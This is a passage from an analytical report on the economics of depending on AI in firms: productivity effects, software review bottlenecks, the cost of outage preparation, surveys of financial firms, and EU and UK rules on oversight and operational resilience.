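The best agents used the assistant least, in about 18% of their chats, so over-reliance is an unlikely explanation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted their routine. When these agents used it, they spent more time away in other chats and took about 9% longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. The assistant sped up the opening of each chat, and the best agents may have used the time saved to start on another customer while the first one waited.

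Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean. Only about 15% of chats got a rating, so some agents in the top fifth had probably been lucky, and their ratings would have fallen anyway. Comparing them with top agents who didn't get the assistant would remove this problem, and Ni and colleagues say random assignment provides that comparison. But the regression model they describe adjusts for each day's average across all agents, not separately for each fifth. A gain of 0.81 points for the lowest fifth, who used the assistant in about 39% of their chats, also seems too large to come from the assistant alone. The slower replies are a more convincing sign of disruption, though they are open to a similar doubt.

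If the disruption is real, it matters for a firm's fallback plans as well as its service, because the best staff are often the people the firm would rely on if the AI failed. A new tool can make their ordinary work worse even when average performance improves. Managers can easily check for this by looking at results for strong and weak performers separately.

### More code, but few more releases

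AI has sped up writing code far more than the steps that follow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return finished changes.

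Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the effects about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records together, and a pull request is a request to add those changes to the main project, usually after someone has reviewed them.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the starting level |
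|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 |

The headline figure, a 180% rise in commits, comes from the last column. It is the sum of separate estimates for the three generations of tools, so it doesn't describe one group of developers who adopted each tool in turn. Autonomous agents account for only 34 of the 180 percentage points.

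The estimates for releases are also less certain than those for code. Among interactive agents, releases rose by 29% for people who adopted Claude Code but by about 1% or less for people who adopted the other two tools. People may also adopt a tool when they are about to do more work, which would inflate the estimates. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but if none of it is, a similar bias could account for a noticeable part of the AI estimates.

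### How much of the gap is review

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean the two must be used in fixed proportions.

This sets a low limit on what faster coding can achieve alone. By their estimates, if human effort at the later stages stays fixed, tripling the amount of code, as autocomplete roughly did, raises releases by about 9%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise them by only 9.5%. In practice, developers who save time on writing code can spend some of it on the later stages, so the real limit is probably higher.

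Human effort in this model includes deciding what to build, fitting changes together and preparing a release, as well as review. The study didn't record how long anyone spent on review, so it can't separate review from the other work. Colleagues usually review code after a developer opens a pull request, so their review can't explain shrinkage before that point. In proportional terms, about three-quarters of the shrinkage between lines of code and releases comes earlier. Some of that reflects developers checking and discarding the AI's code, but some may reflect wordier code.

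If we start from commits instead, about 85% of the shrinkage comes after developers open pull requests. Review could explain much of that, but other evidence suggests there are further bottlenecks. The number of pull requests merged into public projects has grown much faster since early 2025 than before, so a lot of extra code has got through review. A developer can also merge ten more improvements into one project without working on a second project or issuing another release.

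Demand is another limit. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 before the new tools to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Faster review would have got these apps into the store sooner without bringing them more users.

Review can take much more time even if it isn't the main bottleneck. Suppose a team used to open 200 pull requests and issue ten releases a year, and each pull request took half an hour to review. The team spent 100 hours a year on review, or ten hours per release. With the increases in the table, it would open about 496 pull requests and issue 13 releases, so review would take 248 hours, or about 19 hours per release.

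The extra 148 hours would cost $7,400 at $50 an hour, and three more releases could easily be worth that much. But a few senior programmers who have other work may have to put in those hours, and larger changes take longer to review. The data also come mostly from public projects and leave out software that companies build for internal use, where review rules may be stricter.

### The productivity J-curve

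Reorganisation costs are harder to see because they are spread across a whole firm. Productivity can fall after a firm adopts a major technology and later rise above its starting point, a pattern economists call the "productivity J-curve" after its shape on a graph. Staff spend time learning the system and rearranging their work around it before most of the benefit arrives.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern in US manufacturing. They used a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and separate data on about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2021. Manufacturers mostly used AI for tasks such as spotting defects in images, predicting when machines will need repair and forecasting sales. The surveys came before ChatGPT, and only about 23% of plants used any AI.

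The size of the early fall depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Lower productivity with one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Comparing similar plants in 2021 | 1.3% |
| Following the same firms from 2012 to 2017 | About 2% |
| Using managers' answers about AI expertise | 44% |

The third method is meant to isolate AI use unrelated to how well a plant was run. Plants whose managers didn't name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier used 0.08 standard deviations more AI than plants whose managers did, and were about 5% less productive. The method attributes that whole gap to the small difference in AI use, so its estimate for a full standard deviation of AI use is 12 times the gap.

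The 44% could be far off if the managers' answers reflected, even slightly, something else that affects productivity. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks. For example, in two groups of plants where the answers didn't predict AI use, they didn't predict productivity either, which is reassuring. But they also say that the estimate applies only to marginal adopters, about 3% of plants, and isn't typical, so 1% or 2% is a better starting point for a firm planning its budget.

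In the data that follow firms over time, the estimated effect of AI is positive for firms younger than about 13 years and negative for older ones. Among plants at least 25 years old, McElheran and colleagues find that those using more AI dropped management practices that had worked well for them. Fewer of their ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. They estimate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the older plants' losses, but this estimate relies on the same uncertain method as the 44%.

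This result is worrying for oversight because workers who know the targets and see the figures are well placed to notice when a machine's output starts to drift. A plant that stops sharing this information when it brings in AI may save some meeting time but make silent errors harder to find.

AI use was also associated with more half-finished stock, more industrial robots and fewer workers at first. The stock could be a temporary buffer in case a new process stops, but it also ties up money, which is part of the cost of adjusting.

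Later results were better, but the average gains were small. Firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in jobs, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker by 2021. The early fall of about 2% uses a different measure of productivity, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the average firm had made up its losses in four years. The growth figures include only firms that survived. Young firms did better. On the published estimates, output per worker grew about 1.1% more at a five-year-old firm and 0.3% more at a 25-year-old one.

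The J-curve is hard to disprove, because a supporter can treat any disappointing result as the early dip. AI News (2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which AI had changed productivity and employment only modestly over three years. That result fits either a J-curve that has yet to turn upward or AI having had only small effects on most firms so far. Generative AI may be quicker to adopt than factory systems, though Klarna and Commonwealth Bank still had to undo part of their reorganisations.

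### Phased against rapid adoption

No published study seems to compare gradual and all-at-once adoption of the same AI in similar firms, so it is unclear whether adopting AI in stages reduces the dip. IESE, a business school, quotes a researcher whose case study found that giving a generative AI tool to a whole firm without targeting "can backfire spectacularly", sometimes because people expected more than the technology could do. The case study covered only one firm and had no gradual adopter for comparison.

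In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) set out to document uses of AI that had already delivered value. Even if most of the firms they studied had started with small pilots, that wouldn't show that pilots help, because failed projects may have started with pilots too.

Researchers often study staggered rollouts, in which some employees get a tool months before others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did this at the customer-support firm whose AI outages they also studied. Such studies measure the effect of having the tool by comparing employees who have it with those still waiting for it. They can't measure the effect of the rollout's pace, because both groups were part of the same gradual rollout.

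A staggered rollout may not be phased integration, because its later stages needn't depend on earlier results. Alibaba's trial of the AI agent included fewer than 2% of its roughly 38,000 service workers, and the rest got the agent the day after the trial ended. Managers may have watched the results as they came in, but they had no time to complete a full analysis before the wider rollout and use it to decide, for instance, that the algorithm should call workers sooner.

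Staging adoption reduces the total cost of reorganisation only if later plants learn from earlier ones. Suppose a company has ten equal plants, and each loses 2% of a year's output when it adopts AI. If all ten adopt together, the company loses 2% of a year's output. If one adopts each year, the company loses 0.2% a year for ten years, which is the same total. If the first plant's experience halves the loss at the other nine, the total falls to 1.1%. But the last plant waits nine years for any benefit.

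A company with many branches could test phased adoption by randomly choosing 20 branches to adopt an AI all at once and another 20 to expand its use over six months, moving to each new stage only after good results. It would compare the two groups' total output, errors and staff turnover over two years. Serious failures are rare, so the company might not learn from 40 branches whether phasing limits them, but it could learn what the delay costs.

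### A yearly budget for a team of 50

Suppose a team of 50 people processes insurance claims with an AI that drafts decisions. Each person works 1,800 hours a year over 250 days and costs $50 an hour, so the annual payroll is $4.5 million. The AI drafts 120,000 decisions a year, and people check the 24,000 that seem riskiest.

| Protection | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 24,000 decisions at five minutes each, or 2,000 hours | $100,000 |
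| Practice | Two hours a month per person on real claims without the AI | $12,400 |
| Second provider | Contract, engineers' time and testing | $40,000 |
| Drills | Two four-hour sessions a year for everyone, plus 80 hours of preparation | $24,000 |
| Total | | $176,400 |

The total is about 3.9% of the payroll. People still process claims during practice, so the team loses only about 248 hours' worth of work from 1,200 hours of practice if the AI raises output per hour by 26%, the figure used earlier for software developers. If the AI doubles output, the same practice costs $30,000. Two hours a month may also be too little. At the 56 hours a quarter that nuclear operators must work, practice would cost about $116,000, and a minimum standard such as Gan and Gan's detection floor could also require more than the budget allows.

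The budget leaves out the one-off cost of reorganising. A 2% dip for a year, as in the manufacturing data, would cost the team about $90,000. But it would pay most of that just to adopt AI, even without these protections.

The next table divides the yearly cost by the number of failures, which gives the loss that the protections must avoid in each one.

| Failures | Loss to avoid per failure, practice and drills only | With a second provider | With review as well |
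|---|---|---|---|
| 12 a year | $3,000 | $6,400 | $14,700 |
| 4 a year | $9,100 | $19,100 | $44,100 |
| 1 a year | $36,400 | $76,400 | $176,400 |
| 1 every five years | $182,000 | $382,000 | $882,000 |

The working time saved by preparing for AI outages will seldom cover the cost of preparation on its own. A day of the team's work costs $18,000. If a day without the AI reduces output by 40% for an unprepared team and by 15% for a prepared one, preparation saves $4,500 per day of outage. Practice, drills and a second provider together cost $76,400, so they would pay for themselves only if the AI were unavailable for about 17 days a year.

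OpenAI's disruptions in Wu's registry come to about 12.5 working days a year if spread evenly. Even if every disruption had stopped the team's AI completely, preparation would have saved only about $56,000. The case for these protections therefore depends on other losses, such as late-payment penalties or lost customers. If a three-day outage in the busiest week would cost the insurer $500,000 and preparation would prevent most of that loss, one such outage every five years would justify the cost of preparing. If claims can wait until the next day, the team should probably keep the practice and drop the second provider.

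Review needs a separate calculation because it mainly catches individual errors while the AI is running. If 2% of the checked decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, close to the rate for programmers checking AI code, they catch 192 a year. Each caught error must save at least $520 to cover the cost of review. If only 0.1% of the decisions are wrong, reviewers catch about ten errors a year, and each must save about $10,400.

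Review is also the largest item in the budget, so it offers the largest savings. If a better screen let reviewers check a claim in three minutes instead of five without missing more errors, the team would save $40,000 a year, enough to pay for the second provider.

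## What firms report and what regulators require

Managers have to rely mostly on surveys to find out whether other firms pay for protections like those in the claims team's budget. Executives can say what their firm has bought or written down, but they may not know how its staff would cope if the AI failed. Banks are also legally required to have some of these protections, and older rules require pilots and reactor operators to practice regularly.

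### What British financial firms say

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, have surveyed firms about AI four times. They published the latest results in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Neither has a commercial interest in the findings, but firms have an incentive to appear well run when answering their own regulator.

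| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses supplied by outside companies | 17% | About a third | 39% |

The trend is less certain than the table suggests. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and the 2026 survey covered 196. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the questions also changed, and that most detailed findings come from 105 firms that answered the full survey.

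The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Even a tested exit plan may not help much in an outage, because moving a bank's chatbot to another supplier might take six months, while customers need answers the same day.

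Firms also had stronger controls before launching an AI system than afterwards. Human approval and supplier checks were common, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less so. This leaves firms less protected against silent errors like the lender's, which develop after launch. Firms know less about the systems they buy than about those they build. For AI built in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for AI from outside suppliers.

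Some of these figures describe AI systems rather than firms. Outside companies supplied 53% of the most important systems, but ten respondents accounted for 62% of all such systems. Those ten could have bought anywhere from about 24% to 85% of theirs, depending on how many the other respondents bought, so the 53% is a poor guide to what a typical firm does.

Four in five respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend actions for people to carry out. This fits the early stages of phased integration, although the survey doesn't show whether firms will wait for good results before giving agents more autonomy.

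### The 91% figure

Between February and April 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives responsible for AI, data or technology, mostly at large organisations. The resulting report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, found that 91% of executives don't fully understand their firm's AI dependencies. Many articles about AI risk cite this finding. The Next Web's *Monitoring systemic drift may guide the next phase of organizational resilience*, which promotes two consultants' method for spotting such problems, attributes it only to "an AI sovereignty study".

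In the survey, 9% of executives said they had an "excellent" understanding of their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. IBM's press release, *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026), describes the other 91% as people who "don't fully understand" them, a group that would include executives with a good but not excellent understanding.

Executives also reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years. Vendor problems were the leading cause, and other causes included inaccurate models, compliance problems and a lack of skills inside the firm. The average probably includes only the disruptions that reached senior executives. Wu's registry lists 175 disruptions at OpenAI alone over 22 months, and the executives may never have heard about most of them.

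If the claims team had three disruptions a year, its practice, drills and second provider would have to prevent about $25,500 in losses per disruption to cover their cost. In that example, preparation saved $4,500 of work per day of outage, so each disruption would have to last more than five days or cause other losses that preparation could prevent.

In the same survey, 81% said a seven-day outage at their main AI vendor would have severe or critical effects. Few of them have experienced one, so this is a guess, but long interruptions do happen. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access to one of them, Claude Fable 5, on July 1, almost three weeks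 later. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the order, so few firms can have depended on it. A similar order against a model that firms had built their services around for a year would do far more damage.

Having several vendors doesn't necessarily protect a firm from this. In the survey, 73% of executives said their firm used at least two AI vendors, but the main reason was that different parts of the business had made their own choices, and reducing risk ranked last. If a retailer's marketing team uses one model and its support team uses another, neither team has a backup unless it can switch to the other's model. Switching seems to be slow, as 56% said it would take at least six months to move their core AI systems to another vendor.

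IBM reports that firms with the most control over their AI protect 55% more operating profit from AI disruptions than other firms do. In the opening bullet points of its press release, IBM also says that these firms protect "more than half of their operating profit", which is a different claim. Suppose an ordinary firm with $100 million in operating profit protects $2 million of it. A firm with the same profit and 55% more protection would protect $3.1 million, or about 3% of its profit.

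The 55% comes from IBM's estimate of how much downtime loss each group would avoid, relative to its revenue. It isn't a measured difference in profits, and IBM didn't subtract what the extra control cost. Only 7% of the firms were in the best group, and they may have been better run in other ways. The report also advertises IBM Sovereign Core, a product for gaining this kind of control, which is a reason to trust the counts of executives' answers more than the estimate of what control is worth.

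Similarly, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% cost increase to keep multiple vendors if it improved strategic flexibility. They were asked to assume that benefit, and they could agree without spending any money.

### Confidence and testing

Another vendor's survey shows that stated confidence can be unreliable. IT-Online's *Beware the gap between perceived AI readiness and DR capability* (2026) reports on a poll of senior IT decision-makers by Keepit, which sells data backup. In the poll, 94% were confident that their disaster recovery plan covered AI agents, yet 52% had doubts about whether it did. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% expressed both confidence and doubt.

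Keepit emphasises that only 32% of respondents test their recovery plans every month. That figure leaves out firms that test every quarter, which may be often enough. Restoring data is also only part of recovery. It was what the company needed after the PocketOS deletion, but a firm whose chatbot has gone down needs people who can answer customers.

A larger survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC covered 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents had fully formalised plans to keep operating through a cyber incident, and nearly a quarter weren't developing formal plans at all. PwC also sells advice on such plans. The question was about cyber incidents in general, so some firms' plans may not cover the loss of an AI system.

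None of these surveys reports how many firms have tested a manual fallback for an AI system. IBM recommends outage simulations but doesn't say how many firms have run them. A survey could ask when the firm last ran a given service for a full day without its AI, how many people worked on it, and how much of the normal work they completed. Those answers would be harder to exaggerate than a confidence rating because a firm would need records to give them.

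### Two kinds of law

The EU's AI Act is mainly about whether people can trust an AI system. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, including the optional redundancy mentioned earlier. Article 26 requires firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The lender's credit model would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

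A second kind of law starts from the assumption that systems will fail and is meant to keep services running when they do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and monitor suppliers. The UK has similar rules for its own financial firms. Both sets of rules cover AI as one of the technologies a service depends on, although neither was written for it. Shelby argues that a bank can meet every requirement of the first kind of law and still have no way to keep a service running without its AI.

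| | AI Act, high-risk duties | DORA and UK resilience rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the law looks at | The AI system | The service customers rely on |
| What counts as failure | Harm, bias or decisions nobody can explain | The service stops, or recovers too slowly |
| What a supplier is | A source of documents and assurances | Something the firm might lose |
| When it applies | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Since 2025 |

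An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the dates for the EU's AI Act. A bank can't use the delay to put off planning for an AI outage, since the resilience rules already apply.

Both kinds of law leave gaps. Gan and Gan point out that the AI Act doesn't say how overseers should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. Resilience rules usually limit how long a service may be down, so a credit model that stays available while becoming less accurate doesn't breach the limit. The AI Act's accuracy requirement is more relevant to that failure. Shelby notes that different departments tend to handle the two kinds of law and rarely share a list of AI systems. The team watching for drift may therefore know about a failure before the people responsible for the fallback.

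The stop button is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Perez points out that the AI Act is rarely detailed enough to settle who may stop a system, when, and what state is safe to leave it in. Perez examined 40 sets of AI rules in the US, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. That figure is approximate because the two models can share errors. For AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system, which a legal right to stop it wouldn't provide.

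### One bank service, step by step

In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces a fixed set of rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. Under the UK rules, the bank would go through four steps.

The first is mapping, in which the bank names the important service (making customers' payments) and lists everything it depends on, including the model, its supplier, the incoming data and the staff who investigate alerts. The bank can easily leave AI off the list, because it may arrive inside a product the bank has already bought.

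Next, the bank sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it will accept. It might decide that no legitimate payment should be delayed by more than one working day. Shelby would add a limit on errors, so that drift counts as a failure too. For example, the bank could count the model as failed if it misses more than 10% of planted suspicious payments.

The bank then has to show that it can stay within its tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario, such as losing the model for four hours on payday. Suppose the model normally flags 500 payments in an eight-hour day, and each of the bank's 50 investigators can clear 12 a day. The old rules are cruder and flag 2,000 a day. If the bank goes back to them for four hours, they flag 1,000 payments and the investigators clear 300, so 700 are left when the model returns. The investigators can then clear only 100 extra payments a day, so the backlog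 takes seven working days to clear.

The rules worked and the investigators did their jobs, but the bank still exceeded its one-day tolerance by almost a week. Finding this out in an exercise costs less than finding it out on payday. The bank could set the rules to flag only the 300 most suspicious payments in those four hours and accept that some fraud gets through, or it could arrange for trained staff from another department to help.

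The last step is the fallback. If the bank has deleted the old rules, it has no replacement for the model, and Shelby puts the system in the most dangerous of four tiers, for critical AI with no substitute. Such systems need the board's attention, a plan for leaving the supplier and, if possible, engineering work to make them replaceable. A critical system with a fallback belongs in the second tier, where the main task is to rehearse using the fallback. Less important systems need less, though the bank should watch for any that gradually become critical.

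Shelby's central point is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". This applies both to old rules that nobody updates for new kinds of fraud and to staff who no longer practise. The argument seems right to me and fits the evidence on how skills fade. But Shelby's examples are illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured whether banks that follow these steps lose less in an AI failure.

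### Suppliers that many banks share

A bank can practise using its own fallback, but it can't see how many other banks depend on the same supplier. In the 2026 survey, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of reported model-supplier relationships, and the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud relationships. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the advisory group were concerned that suppliers can change their models at short notice. A faulty update could cause errors at many banks on the same day.

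Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system, which brings it under the financial regulators' supervision. The detailed rules date from November 2024, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard wrote in 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury in April for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

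The FCA is relying on its existing rules. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice with AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator expects firms to stress-test their AI, maintain fallback options and know where they depend on a single model. The FCA also said firms' incident reports must include significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful to researchers, because they include failures that a good fallback kept out of the news. If the FCA also recorded what fallback each firm had and published the results without naming firms, researchers could begin to compare prepared and unprepared firms.

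### Rules that require practice

Aviation and nuclear regulators go further than the AI Act by specifying how much recent practice people need. Pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, so a pilot who goes longer than that without a landing no longer qualifies. Reactor operators need seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, which allows much longer gaps. An operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June, about 24 weeks apart, and still meet the minimum in both quarters. Most operators presumably work far more regularly, and the annual operating test would catch some who were rusty. For a firm setting its own practice rule for loan officers, a moving window like the pilots' would be better than a fixed quarter and costs no more.

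A firm also has to count the right activity. Three landings show that a pilot has flown recently, but not how much of the flying was by hand. The 2016 audit found that US regulators weren't measuring manual flying, so they couldn't tell whether their advice to do more of it had worked.

Similarly, a bank might record that every loan officer assessed 20 files last month without recording whether the AI's score was on the screen. Gan and Gan suggest judging practice by whether it keeps staff able to find errors unaided until help arrives. For the bank, that means not only counting files but also giving officers a short test on old files with known outcomes and the score hidden.

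### What compliance costs, and when it becomes a formality

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a firm using a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It estimated that suppliers would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

The Commission's €8,000 estimate for oversight looks low for a system that makes many decisions. At €50 an hour, it pays for 160 hours, enough to check 1,920 decisions at five minutes each. The claims team checks 24,000. With that budget, it could check only about one in twelve of them, or spend less than half a minute on each. The estimate may be enough for a system that makes a few hundred decisions a year.

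There seems to be no official estimate of what it costs a bank to rehearse running a service without its AI. In the 2026 survey, firms named data protection law as their largest regulatory burden, followed by international rules such as the AI Act. This suggests that firms don't find the resilience rules the most expensive, but it could also mean that few have seriously applied them to AI.

Critics object that requiring human oversight can produce little more than a signature. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm. In many of the experiments on reviewers, people missed more than half of the errors, which supports his claim that people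 often can't do this checking.

According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants meaningful human oversight rather than "a box-ticking exercise". The FCA also found that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. Even a fairly formal rule requiring firms to name a person with the authority to stop a system might have helped, because naming someone costs little and is useful in an emergency.

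Resilience rules can become a formality too. A bank can hold a two-hour meeting in which managers talk through an imaginary outage, and record it as a test. It would learn much more by switching the AI off for an afternoon, but this would cause some delays for customers. Instead of documents, regulators could ask for results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught or the amount of work staff completed without the AI. Firms would then have a reason to plant easy errors and pick quiet afternoons, so regulators would have to choose some of the errors and dates themselves.
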